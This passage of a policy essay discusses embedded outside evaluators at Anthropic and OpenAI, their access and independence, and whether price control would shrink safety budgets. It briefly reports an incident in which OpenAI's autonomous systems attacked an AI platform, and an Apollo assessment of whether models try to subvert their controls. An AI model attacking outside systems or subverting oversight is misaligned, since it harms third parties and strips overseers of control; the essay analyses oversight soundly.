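These tools all require an outsider to know what happens inside the company. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked an AI platform, because it arose much earlier in development.

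In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

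An earlier METR project shows what a small team can learn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August and held around fifteen interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to know this well before any harm appeared in its figures.

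The public has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. The terms for that project let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The October terms are narrower and let METR say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

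OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo describes its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of another. The table compares them with the October arrangement at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
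|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company can keep out of the published report | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

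Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviews with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, an unusual rule quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

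Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company has not already approved (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

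Independence is also in doubt. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its August project, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, which removes one conflict of interest. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5bn.

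Gyges is right about authority, which matters more than the friendships. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run the way America's nuclear regulator can close a reactor. A law could give a public body the power to choose the evaluators, guarantee their access and act on their findings. That body could read the unredacted evidence without passing it to competitors. Anthropic notes that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. A levy of 0.2% on revenue of $33bn would raise about $65m a year, which is substantial compared with METR's recent fundraising. Inspection would still not guarantee safety, as San Bruno showed.

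### Would price control take money away from safety?

Opponents of price control could argue that a developer pays for safety out of its profits, so a regulator that takes the profits will get less safety. Anthropic's results make this a serious objection. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $974m on revenue of about $11.6bn. With prices 10% lower and the same sales and costs, it would have lost around $180m. A manager who had to close that gap would first consider cutting work that customers wouldn't miss, including safety work. A regulator that based the safety allowance on past spending could also lock in a budget that was too small to begin with.

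But profit does not guarantee spending on safety. PG&E's gas business earned well above its allowed return in the same years that it deferred necessary safety work, according to its regulator's proposed decision. Price control at least lets a regulator reclaim money for work the company did not do. Competition also puts pressure on safety spending, as the weakened promises to pause suggest, and a dominant developer would face less of that pressure.

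Current profits also do not pay for most of what developers do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141bn by October and still had most of it. This only partly answers the objection, because investors supplied that money hoping for large profits later. If they expected a price cap, they would supply less, and safety research would probably shrink along with developers' other work.

The objection therefore succeeds against a price cap alone. It is weaker against a cap with a protected safety budget, provided the regulator knows what to put in that budget. The regulator could make a reasonable list for secure storage and outside testing. For research into controlling very advanced models, it would have to rely heavily on the developer's judgement, and Ofgem's innovation allowance may be the best template. If customers paid 90%, the $1bn of researchers' salaries would cost shareholders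 $100m, which is small enough for them to approve but large enough that they would ask what the researchers are doing.
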